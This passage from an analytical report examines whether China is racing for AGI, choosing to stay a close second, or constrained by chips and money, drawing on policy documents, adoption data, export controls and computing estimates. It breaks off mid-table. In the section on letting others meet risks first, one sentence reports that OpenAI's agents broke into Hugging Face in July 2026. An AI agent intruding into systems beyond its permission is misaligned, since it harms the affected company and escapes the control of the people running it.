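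Graylin also compares the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. He says America is chasing the stag of superintelligence by itself while China collects hares. The comparison captures the difference in strategy, but it doesn't apply if American laboratories are right in believing they can build superintelligence without China's help.

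Ding has been doubtful about China's own prospects, arguing in a 2023 article that the country had a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it was better at producing new technology than at spreading it. A government that knew its firms were slow to adopt technology would push hardest on adoption, so the deficit gives Beijing a reason to run a programme like AI+. The deficit also means that the theory cannot be used to predict that China will succeed.

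### What AI+ asks for

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) covers six fields:

- In science, it calls for large scientific models and shared research data.
- In industry, which includes farming and services, it wants AI at every stage from design to operation, along with smart farm machinery and AI-driven crop breeding.
- For consumers, it promotes AI phones and computers, connected cars, home devices and wearables.
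- In daily life, it covers virtual teachers, help with medical diagnosis, and care for the old and the very young.
- In government, it extends from automated paperwork to disaster warnings and policing.
- Abroad, it promises open-source technology and help for poorer countries in building up their own AI.

Ministries have since turned this into plans for particular sectors. The NDRC and National Energy Administration issued one for energy, *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy* (2025), and the industry ministry and several other bodies issued one for manufacturing in December 2025. The manufacturing plan, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, includes a goal of selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises for others to copy.

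The best-known part of AI+ is its timetable for "penetration", as the English versions call it. Chongqing, a south-western municipality of about 30 million people, has its own timetable. Its action plan of December 2025 set a deadline a year earlier than the national target. The Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), a five-year plan for AI, then adopted the national figure for 2030.

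| Year | National target | Chongqing's target |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | None | Over 70% |
| 2027 | Over 70% | Over 80% |
| 2030 | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| 2035 | No figure; a full "intelligent economy and smart society" | No figure; AI deeply integrated across the economy and society |

It is unclear what these percentages measure. The Chinese text refers to the 应用普及率 of "new-generation smart terminals, intelligent agents and so on", roughly how widely people have adopted such devices and programs, but it does not specify whether to count people, households, firms or devices. Lin (2025), in *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society*, written for the official *Science and Technology Daily*, takes 70 percent to mean adoption of AI applications across the six fields. Schmidt reads the 90 percent as integration across key sectors. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus'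 integration across key sectors* (2025) stays closer to the Chinese and refers only to devices and agents.

What counts toward the 70 percent matters a great deal. If a phone with an AI assistant counts, China could get most of the way there as people replace their old phones, with little effect on productivity. If the figure means firms that rely on AI agents for their main work, reaching 70 percent by 2027 would be extraordinary.

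Officials were still working out definitions well after they had set the target. In May 2026 the trade newspaper China Electronics News reported that three ministry-level bodies had launched a national standard for defining, grading and testing AI devices. Chongqing's plan, published that July, commits the city to passing 70 percent penetration by the end of 2026 but leaves the 2025 figure blank. It also promises to set up a statistical system for the intelligent economy. Arcesati is probably right to treat the national percentages as signals of where officials and firms should direct their efforts.

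Xu and Chan emphasise that AI+ never mentions AGI, while Johnson, as described above, thinks the programme made applied AGI a benchmark anyway. The text partly supports both readings. It calls for basic research in AI theory, new model architectures, work on several technical paths at once and breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. It also calls for young researchers to explore AI's "uncharted territories". But the section on improving models is only four sentences long in translation, and better models would help adoption as well as progress towards AGI. AI+ is mainly an adoption programme with some frontier research attached. The omission of AGI shows that the State Council chose not to promise it, but doesn't show that the State Council does not want it.

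### How much AI China actually uses

The available counts of AI users in China all show rapid growth but do not agree well. China Electronics News (2025) reported a speech by Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who said that 249 million Chinese internet users used AI at the end of 2024 and 570 million by May 2025, which he described as a doubling in half a year. But the first number comes from CNNIC, the official internet information centre, and the second from QuestMobile, a private data company, so different methods may explain some of the increase. The 570 million would be about 40 percent of the whole population, far above Microsoft's estimate of 15.4 percent of working-age people. The counts depend heavily on whether they include people who use an AI feature inside another app.

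Figures for AI use at work vary in a similar way. Schmidt cites an Edelman poll in which 60 percent of Chinese employees used AI at least weekly, compared with 37 percent of American workers. Among leading Chinese companies, the market-research firm IDC found that more than 60 percent had at least begun to put generative AI into core processes such as research, customer service and marketing.

Much of this use is probably shallow. CAICT, a state think tank under the industry ministry, puts cloud utilisation at about 28 percent in China and roughly 60 percent in the United States, according to DigiChina's forum on the current five-year plan. Most firms reach large models through the cloud, so a firm without it will struggle to do much more than give its staff a chatbot. CAICT seems to agree that much of the use is still shallow, since its *人工智能产业发展研究报告(2025年)* (2026) describes AI's integration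 with the economy as accelerating "from shallow to deep".

Arcesati adds that state-owned enterprises and many government agencies are rigid and not very good with technology, while the local governments that are supposed to pay for AI+ are short of money. She would judge the programme by output per worker in each industry rather than by the number of robots installed. Schmidt and Xu concede that many Chinese humanoid robots cannot reliably do skilled work. Xu noticed that some of the robots walking around the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai were mostly remote-controlled.

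China could be aiming for widespread use of AI even if its results are poor, since governments often fail to achieve what they want. But poor results would weaken the claim that lagging at the frontier does China little harm. That claim depends on China using AI more deeply than its rivals, and the cloud figures suggest that it doesn't.

### Licences before launch

Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must put it through a security assessment and register it with the Cyberspace Administration. Baidu had a demo version of its chatbot, Ernie, in March 2023. According to ChinaTalk, it then waited months for the agency to finish its rules on generative AI and grant a licence, and the process still took some companies several months in early 2025.

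Chongqing's five-year plan suggests what officials care about. It sets thirteen numerical targets, but eleven of them, including 90 percent penetration, are only "anticipated". The two binding targets limit illegal information to 5 percent of training data and require at least 90 percent of what models generate to pass inspection.

The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate cited licensing as evidence that China is not racing, arguing that a government in a hurry would not hold back finished products for months. The believer answered that a cautious government may still believe in AGI, and that prominent Chinese figures who warn of existential risk must think very powerful AI is possible.

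A better objection is that licensing delays only public release. A laboratory can train its next model while it waits, and the rules do not cover systems that a firm uses only internally. A government racing to AGI could easily accept that delay, which would be more of a nuisance to one that wanted as many people as possible using AI as soon as possible. Licensing is therefore evidence against a reckless race, but also against the simplest version of the diffusion view, in which use comes before everything else, because it shows that the government puts political control ahead of both. AI+ includes a line about "optimising" assessment and registration, which suggests that the State Council knows the process has drawbacks.

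### The sceptic's case, and how it has aged

The rest of the sceptic's case in ChinaTalk's debate was mostly about money and scale. The industry ministry had listed AGI as a priority in a funding round, but the projects involved data centres with just 1,024 chips, and the same round covered the metaverse. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) for AI over five years. That came to $28 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion a year intended for Stargate, the American data-centre venture. The bank's money was also for robots and new materials, among other things, and state banks do not like risky research. The believer pointed out that the bank's chairman had singled out computing centres as a priority.

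The sceptic was also unimpressed by Liang Wenfeng's meeting with the premier, saying that if Liang had asked for help with AGI, he had left "empty-handed". In the Government Work Report that followed, the government instead promised widespread use of large models and AI-enabled phones and computers.

ChinaTalk sided with the sceptic but warned that the arguments reflected early 2025 and could date quickly. It said the picture would change if the government or large investors started to concentrate resources radically, or if the tone of public statements changed, and especially if both happened together.

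Some of the numbers are now out of date. Chongqing alone plans to increase its available AI computing power from 30,000 petaflops in 2025 to 150,000 by 2030. It wants clusters of 10,000 chips, about ten times the size of the ministry's 1,024-chip data centres, and is backing research on how to connect 100,000. The conclusion has held up better. In February 2026 Chan found no sign that Beijing was taking over the data centres of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and the head of the National Data Administration was still describing the national computing network as a long-term effort to make better use of scattered resources.

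### Does wanting wide use rule out wanting to lead?

A government can want both widespread use and AGI, as Johnson argues. CSET made the same objection to Schmidt directly. It agreed that China was spreading AI through society faster than the United States, but denied that China had played down AGI in the process.

Chongqing's plan, for example, includes both goals. It sets a target of 90 percent penetration and also backs the Chongqing Institute for General AI, whose task is to develop systems that generalise across fields, learn and evolve on their own, and make decisions based on values. That is much more ambitious than a chatbot that can do several jobs. The city expects to use the results in emergency services, hospitals, schools and traffic control. Chan himself, in High Capacity, gives state-backed laboratories such as the Shanghai AI Lab a key role in foundational research.

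When chips are scarce, the goals of widespread use and AGI conflict. What Beijing does then is better evidence of its priorities than its emphasis on use, which cannot settle the matter. Matt Sheehan argued on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast that a government that wanted an AGI project would be unlikely to tell officials across the country to use AI in local clinics and factories.

Chan similarly argues that a government racing to AGI would have bought as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as it could once Washington allowed the sale. Beijing instead limited imports to protect its own chip industry, even though this held back its frontier AI work. Graylin cites remarks by Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, suggesting that none of the chips had been sold.

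This is strong evidence against a sprint, but much weaker evidence that Beijing is content to be behind. The same choice suits a government that expects a long contest and wants its own chips before the later stages. The 2017 plan's goal of world leadership by 2030 fits that reading. So does the advisers' doubt that AGI is near, because people who think AGI is decades away can want to reach it first without hurrying. The diffusion view is most convincing as a claim that Beijing is not in a hurry, which could change if the advisers changed their minds about how close AGI is.

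Chan lists open models as another indicator, arguing that a state racing for strategic advantage would stop its companies from giving their best work away. Beijing's tolerance of open models may be starting to change. Press reports said it was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones, even as Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that the heads of Chinese laboratories felt no government pressure to close their models.

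## The case that Beijing prefers to be a close second

If lagging does China little harm, Beijing might even prefer it. On this view, the lag is a policy and would persist even if Chinese laboratories could buy all the chips they wanted.

### Forecasts and aims

Two American studies from 2025 predict that China will be a close second, without claiming that it wants to be. One of them, RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), on China's industrial policy for AI, predicts that the country will "likely remain at least a close second place" behind the United States. It bases this forecast on state support and strong private firms, weighed against export controls, wasted chips and immature software. RAND opens by stating that China wants to become the global leader by 2030.

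*Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence on security threats, compares China and the United States on funding, regulation, talent, diffusion, models and compute. It finds that China either trails or has no clear lead in each. Recorded Future therefore expects China to be a close second, though Chinese models may be ahead at times or in some sectors. But it also thinks both countries almost certainly regard leading the race to AGI as critical to their security, so it agrees with the view that China is trying to lead.

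Both studies describe China as wanting to lead in frontier AI but unlikely to succeed. Their forecasts could come true whether Beijing is trying to lead or choosing to be a close second, so they don't help determine which it is doing.

### Who comes near the view

Hardly anyone fully holds the view that Beijing prefers to be a close second. The writers who come closest quote no Chinese official, state plan or government adviser naming second place as the goal, though such a statement may exist in Chinese that they haven't seen. Without such a statement, the view is an inference from how Chinese firms behave and from what a state in China's position would gain by following. Chinese leaders' talk of a "first-mover advantage", which American Affairs points out was already a goal of the 2017 plan, also seems to count against it.

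Sharon Gai, who joined Alibaba in 2017, writes in Computer Weekly's *What Western companies misunderstand about China's AI strategy* that China follows a strategy of "second mover's advantage", taking what others have released, improving it and making it cheaper. Her example in AI is DeepSeek. This is good evidence of a habit among Chinese companies, but it doesn't show that Beijing chose this strategy.

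Miquel Vila, a political risk consultant, argued in UnHerd (2026) that Beijing "may not need to produce the most advanced AI systems", only affordable ones that many people can use. But he also thinks that America's lead worries Beijing, and that China wants both to win the frontier race and to make its systems the world's default. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) says China recognises that the dominant AI power may not have the strongest model, but also says it is committed to becoming a world leader.

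The Chinese adviser who comes closest to making this case is Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often talks with officials at the economic planning agency and several ministries. In his September 2025 essay *China's AI Strategy*, Di writes that American developers, like Daoists seeking immortality, expect a sudden moment of enlightenment that will make their models godlike. He suspects that the moment may never come, and predicts that the American AI bubble will burst during China's current five-year plan, which ends in 2030. He advises investors to reduce their AI holdings near the peak and buy into the surviving companies at a reasonable price a few years later. A government that took this advice would have little reason to spend money on taking the lead now.

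But Di wants China to prevail. He thinks the contest will be decided in third countries, where he would use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to spread Chinese AI, "even at a loss if necessary". He calls for a land-grabbing mentality, which implies moving early. In effect, he would let the Americans build godlike models first while China tried to win foreign users before they did. He also doesn't sound content with second place when he describes Chinese technology companies as overtaking American ones in every sector.

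### Ding Xuexiang's answer at Davos

The official remark that best fits the view came from Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. He was answering questions from Klaus Schwab, the forum's founder, according to China Daily. Ding called AI a revolutionary change and said China was developing it mainly to advance its economy, modernise the country and improve the lives of its 1.4 billion people. He also ruled out "unrestrained international competition", in the translation quoted earlier from the newsletter Geopolitechs. He rules out "excessive" competition in the slightly milder official English version, the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025).

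Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang reiterates China’s AI positions at Davos* (2025) interpreted Ding's unspoken message as "on AI policy, China is not the United States". In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, the sceptic cited Ding's remark as evidence that China lacks a race mentality. The believer dismissed it as diplomacy and thought Ding wanted to avoid frightening American policymakers any further. The believer's reading is plausible, since Ding was speaking to an international audience the day after Donald Trump's inauguration.

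Even at face value, the remark only describes how China will compete. A government can reject unrestrained competition and still intend to win. Ding's best-known analogy that day was that a driver who isn't sure of the brakes will not feel safe accelerating on a motorway, which implies that good brakes let a driver go faster.

Speakers at another Davos discussion, on the AI+ programme, also denied that China was in a race centred on AGI, compute or ever-larger models. They included senior figures from Tencent and Moonshot, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*. Their position supports the diffusion view, but it doesn't show that Beijing has chosen to come second.

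### What a follower saves

The close-second view is more persuasive as economics than as a reading of official statements. A leader has to pay for experiments that fail, while a follower can wait to see what works. *The Imitation Trap*, from AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, gives an example from an unnamed source. Before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, DeepSeek's leaders were looking for something important to work on and considered nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design. Without ChatGPT, the source said, the company would probably be working on self-driving cars by now. DeepSeek committed to large language models after OpenAI had taken the risk of developing them and shown that they worked.

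The cost of reaching a given capability also falls with time, because researchers keep finding ways to reach it with less computing. For illustration, suppose better algorithms cut that cost threefold every year. A follower six months behind would then pay about 58% of what the leader paid (1 ÷ √3). If the cost fell sixfold a year, the follower would pay about 41%.

| Follower's delay | Cost if it falls threefold a year | Cost if it falls sixfold a year |
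|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 3 months | 76 | 64 |
| 6 months | 58 | 41 |
| 12 months | 33 | 17 |

The threefold rate is realistic. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. That is slightly less than a threefold reduction a year.

These figures omit the revenue that a leader earns before anyone catches up. At the threefold rate, the follower saves 42, so leading is more profitable if six months with the better model bring the leader more than 42 in extra profit. A Chinese company may lose less by following than an American one would. *China isn’t trying to beat the U.S. at AI* (Ngai and Leung, 2026) quotes the investor Jun Xu, who argues that the money to be made from AI depends on the cost of white-collar labour, and that Chinese salaries are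 much lower. It also puts China's software market at roughly a quarter of America's $237 billion. A Chinese laboratory that reached a new capability first would have fewer customers at home able to pay a high price for it.

The example also assumes that the follower can buy computing as cheaply as the leader. Chinese developers' chips are scarce or weaker, which may raise the price of each unit of useful computing. At the threefold rate, a price about 1.7 times the leader's would cancel the saving from waiting six months.

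Some knowledge comes only from going first, because a laboratory that tries something new learns why its failed attempts failed. Its staff can use those lessons in the next project, but little of what they learned is visible in the finished product. A follower also has to wait for cheaper methods to become public, rediscover them, or extract them from the leader's models by distillation. If the leading laboratories publish less, costs may fall more slowly for everyone else.

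In one respect, the example understates the follower's savings, because it assumes the follower repeats the leader's mistakes. If the leader spent 40 of its 100 on failed experiments that the follower can skip, a six-month delay at the threefold rate reduces the follower's cost to about 35. Whether following is worthwhile overall depends on the size of these effects, and nobody outside the laboratories has good figures for them.

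### Industries where followers won, and where they didn't

Business research does not generally favour either pioneers or followers. *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), by Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, identified three things a pioneer can gain: a technical lead, first claim on scarce assets, and customers who find it hard to switch. A follower can copy what the pioneer paid to discover, wait until the uncertainty is resolved, or exploit a change in technology or demand that the pioneer is slow to notice. *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), by Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis, studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories and found that almost half of the pioneers had failed. The companies that became early market leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers.

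Thirteen years is much longer than six months, but the reasoning partly applies to AI. Researchers at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, whom Ngai and Leung cite, found that users quickly leave a model that is unreliable or fits their needs badly, which helps a follower. But the scarce assets in AI are the best chips, and American companies have first claim on them.

Solar panels are the clearest case of China starting as a follower and becoming the leader. Bell Laboratories in the United States built the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. From 2000 Germany guaranteed high prices for solar power, which created a large market for panels. Chinese manufacturers bought production machines from Western suppliers, hired people trained abroad and kept cutting prices. By 2022 China had more than 80 percent of the world's capacity at every stage of panel manufacture, according to the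 International Energy Agency. American Affairs argues that China became America's peer by selling good-enough products at very low prices until it cornered the market.

Chinese AI companies already compete on price. Osaji puts the cost of running Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at $1.71 per million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), compared with $11.25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Choyleva, in *China is betting on spreading AI*, cites an estimate that DeepSeek's V4-Flash costs $0.03 per benchmark test, less than a hundredth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. As an example of good-enough AI, she describes a robot on a pig farm in Hebei province that finds the right spot near a pig's tail and gives it a needle-free vaccine, succeeding 93.3 percent of the time.

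The comparison with solar panels is imperfect. A cheap panel produces the same electricity as an expensive one, but a weaker model may fail at a job that a stronger one can do. Chinese panel makers could also buy the best machines in the world, whereas export controls block Chinese chipmakers from buying the equivalent machines for AI chips. Choyleva herself thinks that China is still advancing towards the frontier and that this progress serves diffusion, because a cheap model is more valuable the more it can do.

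Electric cars are a weaker precedent for a close-second strategy than they seem, because Chinese carmakers succeeded more by moving early into a new technology than by copying an old one. They followed foreign carmakers in petrol cars for decades, often through joint ventures, and in 2020 Chinese brands still sold fewer than half of the passenger cars bought in China. They pulled ahead in electric cars, which Beijing had subsidised since 2009, when most established manufacturers were still cautious about them.

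The best-known case of failure is the Soviet chip industry. *AI Under Heaven* recounts a story from Chris Miller's history *Chip War*, in which a Soviet official gave engineers a smuggled Texas-made chip and told them to copy it "one-for-one, without any deviations". American chips were improving so fast that a copy was out of date by the time a factory could produce it. Copying the chip also taught the engineers little about designing or manufacturing the next one. Miller concludes that the policy condemned the Soviet Union to permanent second place.

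Samsung also began as a follower in chips, but did much better. The South Korean company licensed a memory-chip design from the American firm Micron in 1983 and led the world memory market about a decade later. It could buy foreign equipment and had to satisfy customers around the world, who would not have accepted an outdated copy. Like Samsung, Chinese AI laboratories sell abroad and do inventive research of their own, particularly on making models efficient. They lack access to the best equipment, however, as the Soviet engineers did. Asia Times warns that the Chinese system "risks settling for a permanent second-best on the frontier", and several Chinese founders have voiced the same fear.

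None of these precedents shows a state that wanted to stay second. The Soviet Union copied American chips, but not because it liked being behind. Chinese companies took the lead in solar panels and electric cars when they could, and Beijing encouraged them. The Chinese government may have learned from solar panels that following can be a cheap way to take the lead.

### Letting others meet the risks first

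A state might also choose to follow for political reasons. Whoever builds a new kind of AI first is also the first to deal with its failures. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and Chinese regulators could study what had gone wrong without suffering the harm themselves. The leader also faces the effects on jobs first. Di expects AI to destroy jobs without creating many new ones, and fears that this will lead to social conflict. A government with those worries has reason to watch how American workers and voters react before it goes as far.

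This benefit is real but small if the lag is only six months, which is little time to learn from an accident, write rules and enforce them. Following is also risky because, while China lags, its rival has tools that China can't yet match or test its defences against. Vila points out that a more automated Chinese economy would be more vulnerable to AI-generated cyberattacks.

Beijing may also want to avoid provoking Washington, on the theory that openly trying for first place would bring tighter export controls. The record gives this little support. The United States imposed its main chip controls in October 2022, before ChatGPT existed and before any Chinese laboratory was close to leading. Being a close second also draws calls for tougher measures. Anthropic now complains that America has let Chinese AI "trail closely", and wants such measures to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

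Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be large enough, and nobody had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian concludes from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". People in Washington kept talking about China catching up or winning even though evaluations over the previous year had consistently shown Chinese models behind. Staying away from the frontier doesn't do much to ease American concern either. Choyleva reports that in July 2026 the American communications regulator moved to block new foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots.

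China would probably have to fall much further behind before Washington relaxed its export controls. Beijing could still be choosing to stay second in the mistaken hope of avoiding such controls, but after four years of them it would have had time to see that this wasn't working.

### Preference or necessity

The close-second view assumes that someone in Beijing prefers that position, but it is not obvious who. Lin counts 5,100 AI firms in China and argues that competition among them drives the country's progress as much as state direction does. A company that waits for an American laboratory to prove an idea, then quickly copies it, may only be trying to beat a domestic rival to market. Many such decisions could make China a close second without anyone in Beijing choosing that outcome.

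A shortage of money would also produce much the same lag as a deliberate choice to follow. In the earlier example, a developer that can spend only a quarter of what the leader spends has to wait until the cost falls to a quarter of what the leader paid. That takes about fifteen months if costs fall threefold a year and about nine months if they fall sixfold. An outsider could not tell from the delay alone whether the developer lacked the money or chose to save it.

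The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) calls it "an open question" whether China's approach reflects a real preference or an adaptation to necessity. This caution is notable because the commission wanted a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024. Chan again gave both explanations in written testimony to a House committee in 2026. Ngai and Leung describe Chinese AI firms as "leaner by necessity".

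Following for now can also be part of a plan to lead later. CSIS suggests that getting productivity gains from AI sooner might help China build better models and infrastructure. A planner with this view would accept second place this year without preferring it.

The best test would be to see what China did if chips became plentiful. If Beijing preferred second place, it would send the extra chips to hospitals and factories and discourage laboratories from expensive attempts at new capabilities. If it had been following only because it had to, the laboratories would train much larger models and the lag would shrink. China hasn't had unrestricted access to the best chips since ChatGPT appeared, so this hasn't been tested. The closest evidence is Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200. They show that it will accept a longer lag for a while, but they also protect China's chip industry,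 which a country content to follow would need much less.

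## The case that China is second for want of chips and money

Much of the evidence for the constraint view comes from Chinese developers, who say they cannot get enough chips to train the models they want. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek described the shortage in unusual detail at a four-hour meeting with investors on 20 May 2026, according to a transcript that leaked in July and that DeepSeek has not confirmed. In the extracts published in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang says China has almost no gap with the United States in people and calls resources "the biggest bottleneck". He said DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. He estimated that the largest models of the day used about 800 billion parameters at a time, while Chinese ones used tens of billions. To train a model that large, DeepSeek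 would need about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, not counting chips for research. Huawei had allocated it 16,000, fewer than the big internet companies got, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*.

The big companies complain too. Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. That November, after Washington tightened its rules again, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors, "It sets everyone back in China," The Straits Times reported in *Jensen Huang is back*.

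Prices are harder to dismiss than the claims of executives and founders, who may blame chips for a late model or say that money would close the gap because they are raising it. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, about three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

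### How the export controls work

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its best chip that exchanged data with other chips more slowly. Washington revised the limits a year later to cover the H800, and Nvidia designed the much weaker H20. In April 2025 Washington began requiring a licence to sell the H20 to China too. The rules now rely heavily on total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with.

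The second set of controls covers memory. A processor does nothing while it waits for data, so AI chips carry stacks of very fast memory right beside the processor. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of it. Since December 2024 American rules have restricted sales of this memory to China, so a Chinese company that designs a good processor may still be unable to finish the chip.

The third covers the machines that make chips. A lithography machine uses light to print circuits on silicon, and the most advanced type, extreme ultraviolet (EUV), comes only from the Dutch company ASML, which cannot sell it to China. Chinese factories use an older type, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), which shines the light through water and can print 28-nanometre-class features in one exposure. Reaching 7 nanometres takes several exposures of the same layer. Each extra exposure adds cost and another chance of misalignment,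 so more of the chips are faulty.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could avoid much of this by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. The rule that Washington issued on 16 November requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a company headquartered in China with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is the power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers intermediaries that train models for Chinese companies, and that parties to existing arrangements have 90 days to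 obtain a licence.

### Why a shortage slows research

DeepSeek's V3 model became famous for a training cost of about $5.6 million. OKDiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* points out that this covered only the final run, not the earlier research and experiments. That run took nearly 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about eight weeks.

Those experiments take a lot of computing. Before a laboratory commits to a design, it trains many small models to compare ideas, then tests the promising ones on larger models, because an idea that helps a small model may not help a big one. Suppose a laboratory wants to run 20 experiments that each need 1,000 chips for a week. It would finish in one week with 20,000 chips but need five weeks with 4,000, and by then a rival with 20,000 chips could have finished four more rounds of experiments, each building on the one before.

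American laboratories have also shifted computing power from pre-training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text, to post-training, which includes having a model attempt tasks repeatedly and learn from its successes. Qian cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training's share of computing power at OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 67 percent in early 2024 to a projected 7 percent by late 2026, while post-training's share rose from about 5 percent to 55 percent. A Chinese laboratory that saved up its chips for one large pre-training run would therefore still be short of computing power for post-training. Qian adds that researchers in America are reluctant to join Chinese laboratories, where they would have less freedom to try ideas and would earn about an eighth as much, so a shortage of chips can also make it harder to recruit.

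But Liang told investors that work on chain-of-thought, in which a model reasons in steps before answering, requires few chips and depends mainly on ideas. That may be why DeepSeek did so well with R1, a reasoning model.

### How much computing power each side has

Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that, of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, the United States had about 75 percent and China about 15 percent. Its data covered only a fraction of the world's total, and nobody has a full count.

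Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, could make about 750,000 of them in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, which takes the figure from the Liang transcript. Liang estimated that four of Huawei's Ascend 950s do the work of one recent Nvidia chip, so that output would equal roughly 190,000 Nvidia chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the three months to October 2026. If each chip brought in $60,000, including its share of networking sales, Nvidia sold about 1.8 million chips in that quarter, nearly ten times the Nvidia equivalent of Huawei's output for the whole year.

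This is only a rough guide. OKDiario notes that Liang never explained whether his ratio applied to training, to answering users' questions or to both, and that Huawei plans to release the training version of the 950 in the last quarter of 2026. Huawei also compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them, up to 8,192 in one machine. Liang thought such a system could replace Nvidia's, at a somewhat higher price and two years late. He expected to use an Nvidia chip for five years but a Huawei chip for three at most, because older Huawei chips would use too much electricity to be worth running.

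Training on Chinese chips has been difficult. DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train a model called R2 on Huawei hardware and went back to Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware. But Eddie Wu of Alibaba has said that the next generation of Qwen is training on Alibaba's own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei chips again for its next flagship model, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

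China's AI industry has depended heavily on American chips that it could not buy openly. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that rented capacity abroad supplied 24 percent of China's AI computing power and smuggled Nvidia chips another 22 percent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. An analyst at Hutong Research, an advisory firm, put the overseas share at about 30 percent.

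The November rule showed how a fall in the supply of computing power affects Chinese laboratories. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month, but the rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for data-centre capacity in Indonesia, and bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. These setbacks are good evidence that chips limit what Chinese laboratories can do, but weaker evidence of what the laboratories want, since a company content to follow would also be late if it lost much of its computing power.

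### The lithography machine of July 2026

In July 2026 the technology news outlet The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines. The company, Aishengna, was set up in 2023, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. It has absorbed teams from two Chinese developers of lithography equipment and plans to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

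ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented this as an embarrassment for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that in June had expected commercial-scale Chinese production only in the mid-2030s. The forecast may still be right. Aishengna's five machines are less than 4 percent of the about 130 immersion machines ASML plans to ship in 2026, and they still use some critical parts from Japan, as Exame's *China começa a produzir em série sua própria máquina de fazer chips* (2026) reports. Reuters' source said the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's.

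Chinese factories also already have machines of this type, so the new ones will not by themselves make better chips possible. They are mostly insurance against losing access to ASML. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would stop ASML from selling immersion machines to China's main chipmakers and from servicing the ones they own, according to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*. A Chinese supplier would reduce the harm, though 25 machines over two years could not replace ASML. China has also built a prototype EUV machine, but it is still years from production. Even the state-run Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* quotes a telecoms analyst, Xiang Ligang, who names the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck and expects the gap between the best American and Chinese models to persist "for quite some time".

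### Money, compared like for like

Announcements of Chinese AI spending often give a total for several years, while American companies report annually, so the table converts the Chinese totals to annual averages. The ByteDance figure comes from a *Financial Times* report of December 2025 and the Tencent figure from its accounts. The American figure comes from Brookings and covers the four largest cloud companies.

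| Spender | Sum | Average per year | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 380 billion yuan over three years from 2025 | $17.5 billion | Cloud and AI hardware |
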